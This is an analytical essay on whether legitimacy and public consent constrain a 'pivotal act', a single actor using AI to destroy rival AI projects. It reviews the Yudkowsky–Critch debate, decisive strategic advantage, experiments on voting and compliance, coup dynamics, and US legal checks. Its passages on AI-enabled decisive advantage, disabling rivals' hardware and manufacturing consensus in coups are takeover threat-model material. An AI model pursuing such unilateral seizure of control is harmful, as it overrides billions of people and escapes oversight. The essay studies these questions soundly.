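# Legitimacy and public consent as constraints on decisive action with AI

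## Decisive acts, joint processes and two meanings of legitimacy

Political legitimacy can mean either the right to make decisions that bind other people or those people's belief that the decider has that right. The idea entered AI strategy through a disagreement about the danger of superintelligence. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some researchers think a superintelligence could kill everyone if its makers failed to control its aims. On that view, one careful developer does not make the world safe, because a careless one may follow a few months later and somebody has to stop it.

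People disagree about who should end the danger from competing AI projects. One proposal is a *decisive act*, in which a single actor ends it with one large action. The alternative is a *joint process*, in which many institutions reach the same result by each doing a part. Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two internet forums where much of this argument took place, call these a "pivotal act" and a "pivotal process". A decisive act would affect billions of people whom nobody had asked. That may be only a moral objection, or it may also be a practical reason why the act would fail.

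### The argument for a single act

The forum term "pivotal act" originally had a wider meaning. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the work of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), first defined it in its entry *Pivotal act* as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry's examples include raising human intelligence and running copies of human researchers at high speed on computers, neither of which involves attacking anyone. According to Arbital, by late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that overturn the strategic situation and secure a good outcome, or make one much more likely. The dispute about legitimacy concerns pivotal acts that use force.

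The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for a decisive act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that if the big companies all held back, they would only delay the danger, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large AI systems, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, he wrote, five others will be able to. The leader could build a system too weak to be dangerous, but that wouldn't prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky concluded that while only one or a few actors have AGI, somebody must use it for a task large enough to stop the rest.

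Yudkowsky's example of such a task was "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy the world's AI chips. He said that he did not advocate this, and that steering such machines through an environment as complicated as the Earth would be needlessly difficult. He used the example as a mild overestimate of the power a real act would need. He chose something nobody would do because every decisive act he knew of was outside what people will discuss politically, and he expected that to remain true.

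Yudkowsky argued that no gentler option, or "pivotal weak act", exists. Such an act would have to meet three conditions: an AI too weak to do serious harm could perform it, it would keep every other AGI from destroying the world for a year or more, and people could not do it now without the AI. These conditions conflict. People would have to carry out any plan they can already think of against opponents of about equal ability who do not want the problem solved. To beat those opponents, the AI has to find moves that people could not find, and a system able to do that is dangerous if its aims are wrong. Yudkowsky compared such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the right design.

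This reasoning is hard to fault for an actor working against everyone else, but it makes a political assumption that the others are opposed. If they came to want the same outcome, some measures would need only an agreement to restrict chips, not a superhuman system. By 2026, Yudkowsky himself was arguing for a treaty. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he wrote that unlawful violence could not stop AI and would lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. He was talking about individuals who attack companies, so he was not retracting his earlier claims about the powers of a controlled AGI. But his argument shows that one person can believe both that the danger is extreme and that the authority behind the use of force affects whether it works.

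### The joint alternative

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepted Yudkowsky's point about weak acts but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if any single action strong enough to work is also very dangerous, people should stop looking for a single actor to perform it. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) illustrates the distinction between a pivotal act and a pivotal process with the example of an "AI immune system". Suppose the whole internet becomes far more secure and includes a network of devices that can emit an electromagnetic pulse to physically disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately made the changes, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions.

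The example is useful because the same devices end up in the same places by either route, and only the process differs. Critch argued that the joint route is safer, because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier, because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people willing to attack their neighbours or alarm everyone else by planning to. Critch had argued in an earlier essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. Critch allowed that humanity might not solve the many coordination problems the joint process would involve.

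Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. These are fair questions. Even when many institutions share the work of a "joint" process, they may still force it on those who stayed out. Their involvement doesn't mean that the people affected have agreed, though it may make that agreement easier to get.

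The two options are better seen as ends of a range. One commenter on Critch's earlier essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build a godlike AI in a basement would need no political skill, while somebody who could win over the whole world would need no technology, and any realistic plan uses some of each. Critch welcomed the correction. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *pivotal acts means something specific* went further and wanted to drop the term "pivotal act", arguing that it artificially divides the range of possible actions and nudges people towards heroic ones. The complaint is reasonable, since a government that acts alone but under its own law, or a small alliance that acts against the wishes of everyone else, sits somewhere in the middle.

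### How far ahead one actor could get

How much technical ability a single actor could bring to a decisive act depends on its *lead* and *takeoff speed* together. The lead is the time by which the first AI developer is ahead of the next, and takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and the follower trails by *L* months. The leader's system then scores 2^(L/d) times as high as the follower's. With a six-month lead, this factor is about 1.4 if the doubling time is a year and 64 if it is one month.

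Some strategists expect worse than that for the follower. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe their reasoning as the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, the speed of progress depends on how good one's systems already are. Whoever crosses that threshold first therefore pulls away at a growing rate, and a small lead becomes permanent. The leader then applies its AI to weapons, cyberattack and industrial production, and eventually gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is enough superiority to impose its preferred outcome on all others and keep doing so. It could then shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by attack.

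Amadori and colleagues report two other schools of thought that reject this view. One expects people to lose control of the AI, so that nobody can use the advantage. The other expects AI to change economies without overturning the military balance. The paper also notes a gap in the doctrine, since a state that has won the race may be unable to maintain its own internal stability. Superiority over foreign rivals does not guarantee that a state's own officials will obey it.

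Finally, the *offence–defence balance* is whether a given technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. It affects whether anyone needs a decisive act at all. A commenter on Critch's earlier essay asked why the holder of a safe AGI should not leave other projects running and protect people from them, for instance by deploying vaccines against engineered viruses or by threatening to shut down any AI that attacked. The commenter later conceded that technology often favours the attacker, and that a careful project might lose its lead to less careful ones because safety takes time. If defence is easy, though, the choice between a forcible act and a joint process is much less urgent.

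### Believing in a right and having one

The word "legitimacy" has two established meanings, and people switch between them when arguing about AI. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish the two in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it does. The second can be called *perceived legitimacy*, which is an audience's belief that an actor has the right to decide a matter, so that its decision should be accepted. *Normative legitimacy* is actually having that right, whatever anyone believes.

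The study of perceived legitimacy goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) observed that every system of authority tries to cultivate a belief in its own legitimacy, rather than relying only on people's interests, feelings or ideals. He thought this belief produces steadier obedience than self-interest or habit does.

The political theorist David Beetham found it badly misleading to define legitimacy as nothing but belief. On that definition, rulers could create legitimacy with a good publicity campaign, and the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 would be a failure of public relations. In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) proposed that power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of their beliefs, which is different from their currently believing it legitimate. His example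 was the British electoral system. The country believed in representation, but election results had drifted away from the share of votes cast, so the system's legitimacy had weakened before most people noticed. Similarly, public calm on the first day of a decisive act would be weak evidence of how people will judge it once they compare it with their existing beliefs about who may use force and on whose behalf.

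Beetham also wrote that power without legitimacy does not necessarily collapse. Incentives and punishments can sustain it, but it then needs more coercion, which is expensive, and has nothing to fall back on if the coercion fails. Even if it survives, people do worse work under it. For example, a teacher whose pupils do not respect them spends the lesson keeping order and teaches less.

Philosophers disagree about the normative question of where the right to rule comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) presents John Rawls's view as one leading answer. Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only when it is exercised under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Thomas Christiano bases legitimacy on equality and argues that only democracy treats people publicly as equals. A laboratory that disabled the world's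 AI hardware on its own judgement would fail both tests, even if its judgement were correct. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better by itself gives someone the right to command. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this idea to rule by a superintelligent AI, and it also applies to people who control such an AI.

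Defenders of the decisive act have a serious reply. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act better on the reasons that already apply to them, and everybody has a reason to avoid extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats it as an open question whether a decision can be legitimate without democracy when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to respond. A defender would claim that all three conditions hold, but the claim about evidence is weak because experts still disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. Raz's test is also hard to meet. As Rost points out, it requires that people can judge the authority's record, and an actor that does one unprecedented thing has no record.

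Only perceived legitimacy affects events directly, because people and governments act on what they believe, as when an engineer refuses an order or a government closes its ports. Normative legitimacy affects events only by giving people good grounds for those beliefs, but it still matters when nobody resists. If an actor too strong to oppose stopped all dangerous AI projects without violence and then governed kindly, every practical objection would have failed. But one party would still have decided for everyone, and the rest would have no means of contesting it. Philip Pettit, whom Rost cites on this point, counts such a position as domination however well its holder behaves. Evidence about how often illegitimate acts succeed therefore does not settle whether they are wrong.

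*Public consent* is narrower than either kind of legitimacy. It means the agreement of the affected population, given by vote, through representatives or in opinion surveys. Beetham argues that consent confers legitimacy through public actions, such as voting or swearing an oath, which bind the people who take part. Answering a survey does not bind anyone, so it is a weaker form of consent. A government's agreement also does not always represent that of its people. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that the consent of states is enough to make an international institution legitimate, partly because many states are not democracies. A joint process could therefore have the agreement of many governments but little public consent.

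### Whose belief counts

Perceived legitimacy always depends on who is judging, and four audiences matter here because each can withhold something different. *Implementers* are the people whose work an act needs, such as officials, soldiers, engineers and suppliers, and they can refuse to do it. Voters can remove a government or cut off funding for its policy. Allies control bases, intelligence and parts of the chip supply. Rivals can withhold little except restraint, but that may matter more than anything the other three provide.

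These audiences will judge differently. An order that a legislature has approved may satisfy soldiers and voters at home while a rival government sees it as an attack on its territory. Beetham measures power against the beliefs of a particular society, and the four audiences do not all belong to one society, so we should expect them to differ on his account. An actor may need consent from only some of them. Beetham notes that in most historical societies, rulers sought consent from their most significant subordinates and ignored the rest.

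### An objection to the word

Critch's earlier essay originally spoke of "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A commenter called the adjective a "conceptual smudge" and thought the debate would do better without it. The commenter compared the case to somebody developing a COVID test in 2020. One can say that the test does not work, that it has side effects, that the regulator has not approved it or that the boss will not allow it. Saying that it "isn't legitimate" blends these claims together, as if each implied the others. The commenter did think it very important that other people would notice a laboratory trying to stop everyone else's AI work and would get angry, but one can state that prediction without the word "legitimate". Critch called the comment a favourite piece of feedback and changed the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

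The objection is right about loose usage. An act may be illegal, unpopular or likely to bring punishment, and it is often one of these without being the others. Many lawful taxes are unpopular, for example, and some crimes are popular. Beetham had already drawn some of these distinctions. On his account, power can fail by breaking established rules (illegitimacy), by resting on rules that people cannot justify from shared beliefs (legitimacy deficit), or by losing the expressed consent of those under it (delegitimation). Critch's new wording covers only the third. Beetham's list rightly omits the likelihood of punishment, because a rival may strike back at a lawful act simply because it stands to lose from it.

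People who invoke legitimacy against the decisive act usually have one of three causal claims in mind. The evidence for each is easy to misread, mainly because self-interest could explain it instead of legitimacy.

The most common claim is that an illegitimate act provokes resistance. Rivals who see it coming might launch a *preventive attack*, using force now to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Other states might turn to *counterbalancing*, taking measures to offset a powerful state, from denying it bases to forming alliances. But states have done both to powers whose right to act they did not much question. Supporting the claim therefore requires showing that the same act, with the same winners and losers, would have met less resistance if a body that people recognised had authorised it.

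A second claim is that such an act destroys cooperation the actor will need later, for example to carry out inspections or keep new projects from starting. An actor that has overridden everyone once will find it hard to make a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe because breaking it would harm the actor or be impossible. Here too, another explanation has to be ruled out, because partners might withdraw out of fear of the actor's strength, whether or not they think it had the right to act.

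The third claim is that democratic institutions cannot carry out an illegitimate act at all, because it has to pass through legislatures, courts, chains of command and technical staff, and enough of them would refuse. This refusal would come before the act, and a decisive strategic advantage over foreign rivals would not prevent it as long as the actor still depends on people to do the work. The claim about resistance, by contrast, gets weaker the further ahead the actor is. The claim about cooperation depends mostly on how much upkeep the result needs. If the act ended the danger immediately and permanently, there would be little left to cooperate on.

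## Whether an authorised decision wins more cooperation

All three claims assume that people respond to who made a decision, and how, as well as to what the decision does. Researchers can test this by keeping a rule the same, changing who chooses it, and seeing whether people behave differently. Economists have run such experiments since about 1990. Criminologists have studied whether people obey the law more when they think the police treat them fairly, and political scientists have studied whether the public supports a war more readily when an international body has approved it.

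### The same rule, chosen or imposed

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) put 276 Brown University students into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma for money, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected, but a player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10. Defecting therefore earned more whatever the other player did, and by the tenth round only 7% of choices were cooperative.

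The students then voted on whether to impose a 12-point fine on anyone who defected against a cooperator. With the fine, a player could expect to earn more points by cooperating than by defecting only if they were at least 94% sure that the other player would cooperate too. A group could settle into everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, depending on what its members expected of each other. In the vote, 53% of the students supported the fine.

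It would be misleading simply to compare groups that voted for the fine with groups that had no choice about it. Groups that choose a fine contain more people who like to cooperate, and those people might have cooperated anyway. Economists call this a selection effect. To remove it, the experimenters had everybody vote and then let a computer decide at random whether a group's vote would count. If it did not count, the computer imposed or withheld the fine at random. Players learned whether the vote or the computer had decided, but not how the others had voted. The experimenters could then compare students who had cast the same vote and faced the same game, and who differed only in who had chosen it. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round under the fine:

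| | The group's vote decided | The computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Voted against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% |

Among supporters of the fine, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when the vote had decided the outcome. Among opponents, whether the vote had decided made no difference at first. They cooperated more in some of the middle rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but this increase had faded by the end.

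Cooperation was about 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. Dal Bó and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to the fine itself, 4 to selection and 14 to the players having chosen the fine. The fine therefore raised cooperation about 40% more when the players had chosen it.

The vote may have affected cooperation only by giving players information, since anyone whose group had adopted the fine could infer that others supported it. To test this, the experimenters ran further sessions with 148 students and told some groups that at least two members had voted for the fine, although the computer had imposed it. Supporters in those groups cooperated 62.5% of the time in the first round, well below 82%. On these figures, information accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

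This is good evidence that procedure can matter by itself, but the samples are small. The 24-point gap compares 55 students with 33. A stricter test used only groups that had split two against two, where chance alone decided whether the fine came from the vote. Over the ten rounds, cooperation was 52% when the fine came from the vote and 44% when it did not, but there were only eleven such groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

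### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, reanalysed these data with a method that does not require overriding anyone's vote. In groups that had voted for the fine, they weighted the cooperation rates of supporters and opponents by each camp's share of the whole population instead of its share of those groups. This reduced the gap in cooperation between chosen and imposed fines from 22 percentage points to 13 (61% against 48%). A gap of 13 points would arise by chance about one time in 25.

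The same paper reports a new experiment in which the effect did not appear. At the University of York, 216 students spent 20 minutes adding up two-digit numbers, with the internet available as a distraction. They earned either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on the pay scheme, and a computer chose for the others. After the correction for selection, students on piece rates got 44.6 answers right if their group had voted and 41.0 if it had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the correction, the gap would have been 6.8 answers and statistically significant, wrongly suggesting that voting had an effect.

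In the Brown experiment, students' choices affected each other's earnings, and a student who cooperated alone lost money. This was not true in the York experiment, where students could work hard whatever the others did. The experimenters suggest that voting works partly by changing what people expect of each other, which would explain why it had no effect on the arithmetic task. This is a plausible guess based on two experiments.

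The wider evidence is mixed. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) cites about two dozen papers that found more cooperation under democratically chosen rules or leaders, and sixteen that found no effect, a mixed effect or a negative one. It concludes that the effect is not an established regularity in cooperation games. The tally may also overstate the support for the effect, because positive results are easier to publish.

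It is also unclear how much of the positive evidence is about legitimacy. Selection explains some of it. Voting can also signal what people intend to do. Somebody who votes to punish free riders shows that they probably intend to contribute, and people who cooperate only when others do will then join in. The effect is due to legitimacy only if people feel more bound by a rule because they helped make it. Markussen and Tyran call this the motivation channel and read the Brown experiment as mostly an example of it.

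The distinction matters when applying findings from groups of four to a country. One experiment in the review found a much stronger effect in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. One would expect this from signalling, because a vote's result in a large group reveals little about any one member. A citizen learns almost nothing about a particular stranger from a national vote. A feeling of obligation could survive in a large population, but researchers have hardly tested this. Dal Bó and colleagues doubted how far their result applied to states.

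Several other findings bear on who could authorise an act against AI projects, and for how long that authority would help:

- Losing a vote can cancel the benefit. In a 2020 experiment by Carlo Gallier, as Markussen and Tyran describe it, democratic choice made supporters of a sanction contribute more and made the overruled minority contribute less by about the same amount.
- Culture may reverse the effect. Swiss participants in a 2006 experiment complied more with a mild penalty that they had voted for. When other researchers repeated the experiment in China, people cooperated more under an imposed rule.
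- The benefit may not outlast the people who voted. In *Inherited Institutions*, a rule raised cooperation among those who had adopted it but gained nothing from that history when a second group inherited it. Rejection by vote did carry over, and it lowered cooperation in the second group about as much as in the first.
- People notice a rigged procedure. Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2018), in *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, ran online elections in which some voters had to pay for their vote to count, some were offered bribes, or poorer voters could not take part. Compliance fell substantially afterwards, but only with rules that asked people to act for the benefit of others.
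- Making participation costly weakens it. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026), higher voting costs went with more abstention and smaller contributions to the group.

The Chinese result comes from ordinary participants in a game, so it is limited evidence of how officials in Beijing would respond to a foreign demand. But it undermines the assumption that a procedure that increases cooperation in one population will do so in all of them. The finding about rejection is more worrying for anyone considering a decisive act. If a legislature or an international body voted the act down, going ahead with it, even years later, might be worse than never having asked. An actor who expects to lose the vote therefore has a reason not to hold one.

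### Fair treatment and obedience to the law

Laboratory games can isolate a cause, but their stakes are small. Research on ordinary law-breaking deals with real obligations but is worse at isolating causes. Its most influential figure is the psychologist Tom Tyler. His *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) argued that people judge the police and courts largely by whether their procedures are fair, and less by whether the outcome suits them. In his account, people who see the procedures as fair come to regard the authorities as legitimate, and then obey more from obligation than from fear of punishment. Criminologists call this perceived fairness "procedural justice".

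*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies covering about 112,000 people. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy had a substantial correlation of 0.47. The correlation with compliance was only 0.14 for legitimacy and 0.10 for fairness. Squaring 0.14 gives about 0.02, so beliefs about legitimacy account for about 2% of the differences in compliance between people. In data from the European Social Survey, the correlation between legitimacy and compliance ranged from roughly zero in Ukraine to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain.

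Studies that followed people over time give a somewhat better result for legitimacy. Its correlation with compliance was 0.22 across seven samples, or 0.19 after a correction for missing unfavourable studies. Fairness had no detectable direct effect on compliance in these samples once the analysis took legitimacy into account. Any effect it had was indirect, through legitimacy, as Tyler's theory predicts. Multiplying the two steps of that path (0.32 and 0.21) gives a small overall effect of about 0.07.

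Even these figures may overstate the effect, because a correlation does not show which way the influence runs. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that nobody had plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner and colleagues, 2019) sets out the alternatives this criticism raised. People who already respect the police may interpret the same encounter as fairer, and people who obey the law may think better of those who enforce it. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* describes an earlier form of the same dispute, over why Americans accept Supreme Court rulings they dislike, in which neither side could settle which belief came first.

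Some evidence suggests that belief in the law's legitimacy leads people to see the authorities as fair, rather than the other way round. Walters and Bolger describe a study of young men with long records of delinquency. Their belief in the law's legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but how fair they thought the authorities were at 18 did not predict their belief in legitimacy a year later. A 2013 review raises a different problem for the theory. It found that police programmes designed to treat people more fairly improved compliance and cooperation but did not make people regard the police as more legitimate. If so, fair treatment may work by some other route, such as making encounters less hostile.

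Experiments can settle the direction of cause, at least for attitudes. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) gave 2,003 American adults different versions of a story about a traffic stop. Reading about better treatment led people to see the police as more legitimate, but it did not significantly change whether they intended to comply. Nagin and Telep revisited their criticism in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). They found encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing improves how citizens see the police, but no comparable evidence of less crime. They now defend fair procedure mainly as valuable in itself and make "more modest predictions" about obedience.

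I think the critics have the better of this argument on behaviour, while Tyler's supporters have it on belief.

Fair procedures seem to make an authority look more legitimate. But most people already obey most laws out of habit, self-interest or their own morals, so legitimacy can add little to compliance. People have no habit of obeying an unprecedented order, so legitimacy could matter more there, although none of these studies tested this.

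### Approval for the use of force

An act against foreign AI projects would resemble a military operation more than a traffic stop. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) used existing survey data and an experiment about a hypothetical American operation, and found evidence that the positions of international institutions affect whether Americans support using force. A government could therefore gain domestic support by seeking an international institution's approval, even if the institution contributed no troops.

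The study's title suggests an explanation that has little to do with legitimacy. Voters know that a president may exaggerate a threat, and foreign governments' agreement gives them a second opinion on whether the threat is real. Approval may also suggest that allies will share the costs, or that the operation is more likely to succeed. To isolate the effect of legitimacy, researchers would have to tell every respondent the same things about the threat, the costs and the chance of success, and vary only who had approved the operation.

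For AI, the second opinion could matter a great deal. A company or government that wants to disable its competitors has an obvious motive to overstate the danger. Independent confirmation from states that would gain nothing from disabling them would make the warning more credible, whatever people thought about who had the right to decide.

Support in a survey is also a poor guide to whether the public will restrain a government. The political scientist Sarah Maxey, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes how public support for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and deference to the president both rose at the start. This allowed institutional changes that proved hard to reverse after the public turned against the wars. A decisive act might be over before the initial support faded.

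### From small stakes to an act against AI projects

The experiments on voting measured what people did, but for very little money. In the Brown experiment, 50 points were worth a dollar, so the fine was 24 cents. The studies of war and many of those on policing dealt with serious matters but asked people only about their opinions or intentions. Nobody has tested whether authorisation changes what people do when they believe that millions of lives, or their country's security, depend on it. Higher stakes could outweigh people's concern for procedure, or they could make people insist on it. The 14-point effect at Brown is therefore evidence that procedure can change behaviour, but it can't be used to estimate how many engineers would obey an order.

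The structure of the games probably applies to AI better than the numbers do. An agreement to limit AI chips resembles the Brown game with the fine, because each country may be willing to hold back only if it expects the others to do the same. A shared decision could help by making everyone's restraint more predictable. But the countries and companies that most need to be stopped would have voted against the act. At Brown, the vote did not change opponents' behaviour in the first round, and a decisive act may not have a second round.

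How much a moderate effect matters also depends on how many people can block the act. Suppose the act needs the cooperation of all fifty people involved, and each decides independently. If each has a 95% chance of cooperating, the act succeeds about 8% of the time. If authorisation raises that chance to 98%, it succeeds about 36% of the time. But if the actor can quickly replace anyone who refuses, the same increase makes almost no difference.

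## When officials, soldiers and engineers refuse to carry out an act

A president who orders the destruction of foreign data centres depends on other people to do it. Lawyers have to clear the order, officers pass it on, technicians run the attack and companies supply the software. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that rulers have no power of their own. They rely on authority, skilled people, money, materials and the ability to punish, and they have these only as long as other people cooperate, including the police who enforce punishments.

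The Kapp Putsch is a standard example. In March 1920, troops supporting the nationalist Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin, and the elected German government fled. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to release money, and a general strike stopped much of the country. Kapp gave up after four days, although the troops still held the capital.

Sharp's theory is about obedience, which is broader than legitimacy. He wrote that people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest and indifference, as well as a feeling of moral obligation. An actor who lacks legitimacy can therefore still be obeyed for the other reasons. The social scientist Brian Martin objected in 1989 that Sharp treated obedience too much as an individual choice and neglected the structures people work in. The division of labour, for example, can keep people from knowing what they are helping with. Most of the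 more than 100,000 people who worked on the first atomic bomb did not know what they were making, so they could not refuse on that basis.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

The calculation about fifty people whose cooperation an act needs assumed that each decides independently, but people watch each other. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this behaviour decides most military coups. As the researcher Tom Davidson summarises the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, soldiers do not want to fight each other, so they mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. They may also gather the senior generals, declare that everyone present supports the coup and wait for someone to object. If nobody does, each general concludes that the others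 agree.

An official who considers an order illegitimate could refuse it even when the act is likely to succeed. Suppose the official thinks the act will succeed with probability *p*. Refusing brings a penalty *R* if the act succeeds, perhaps the loss of a career, and obeying brings a penalty *O* if it fails, perhaps a prison sentence. If nothing else matters, the official should obey when *p* is greater than O/(O + R). If *O* is four times as large as *R*, this threshold is 80%. Now add a burden *M* for taking part in something the official believes nobody had the right to order. The threshold rises to (O + M)/(O + R), which in this example is 90% if *M* is half of *R*. Once *M* is as large as *R*, the official refuses however likely success is.

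Legitimacy also affects *p*, because officials who think their colleagues will find an order illegitimate expect it to fail. A court ruling or a vote in the legislature can change everyone's expectations on the same day, even though judges and legislators command no troops. Refusals should therefore cluster, with most illegitimate orders meeting hardly any and a few meeting so many that they fail completely.

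Singh's account partly undercuts the expectation that a lack of legitimacy will stop an act. Davidson points out that a tenth of an army can win against the wishes of the rest if the rest do not know that they agree with each other. But he also describes a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so many people had stopped cooperating. He notes that coups are very rare in robust democracies, and that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

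Coup plotters have to persuade people to stop obeying the recognised government, whereas a sitting president who orders a decisive act already heads it. People expect each other to follow a president's orders, so the objectors are the ones who have to organise. Evidence from failed coups therefore probably overstates how easily officials could stop an elected leader.

### What a president's order would have to pass

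An American president who wanted to end the danger from competing AI projects would have to stop both foreign projects and those of other American companies, and the law treats the two kinds of project very differently.

For the foreign part, the president could use a covert operation. American law requires a written presidential finding and notice to the intelligence committees of Congress, but in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders. For open military action, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without congressional approval to report to Congress within 48 hours and generally to stop after 60 days. In 2011, the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya beyond that limit by arguing that the operation did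 not amount to "hostilities". A president who ordered a one-night cyberattack would not need that argument, because the attack would end well before the 60-day limit.

Congress also controls spending, and in 1973, after years of war, it used this power to end American bombing in Indochina. But a president can start an attack with forces that Congress has already paid for, so refusing funds would mainly affect what comes afterwards, such as years of inspections.

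Courts are a more serious obstacle to the domestic part. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger soldiers. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In a concurring opinion that became the standard guide to presidential power, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman thought the decision was wrong but returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

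This is good evidence that a democratic leader can give way to a court while believing that lives are at stake. If a president tried to shut down AI companies, they would have the same right to sue as the steel companies did. But the government held the mills for 55 days before the final ruling. Seized mills could still be returned after that delay, but a court could not restore a data centre that the government had already destroyed. American judges also usually avoid deciding whether a president may use force abroad, so the owners of foreign data centres could expect little help from them.

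Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but it covers less than people often assume. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, so soldiers who refuse one risk a court-martial if they are wrong. Soldiers who obey an unlawful order have the defence of superior orders unless they knew that the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense would have known. A military court applied this test to Lieutenant William Calley after the My Lai massacre of Vietnamese villagers. An order to shoot civilians is obviously unlawful, but an order to run malicious software on a foreign computer is not, even if the president had no authority to give it.

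Government lawyers are better placed to refuse, because they see an order early and their job is to judge whether it is legal. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials refused to certify a secret surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had authorised after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bush renewed it without their approval. The acting attorney general, the director of the FBI and several others prepared to resign together, and Bush agreed to changes within days. The dispute took place in secret, without a court or a public vote. However, the programme had already been running for more than two years.

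Leaks are easier than refusals because one person can expose a plan. If 500 people know of it and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that somebody does is over 99%. With 50 people, it is about 40%. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between AI's power and people's control of it. AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has documented six named and sixteen anonymous cases of insiders raising concerns. A leak before an act could also help potential refusers find each other. But governments have kept some very large projects from the public, including the atomic bomb, although Soviet spies knew about it.

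These legal hurdles work best against an act that takes months. They can stop a quick one only if the people who would carry it out refuse to proceed without authorisation.

### When the actor is a company

A company would start from a much weaker position. American law makes it a crime to damage other people's computers without authorisation, and the exception for authorised intelligence and police work does not cover a company acting on its own. Its staff would have no duty to obey and could resign or call the police. Its directors, investors and cloud providers could also withdraw support. But a company can hire people who already believe in its mission, and they would be less likely to refuse than a random group of engineers.

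OpenAI's board crisis shows what can happen when a company's staff reject a decision its directors were entitled to make. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors gave staff few details. By 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had offered Altman a job, and most employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

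A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors therefore had formal authority but could not run the company without its staff, which fits Sharp's theory well.

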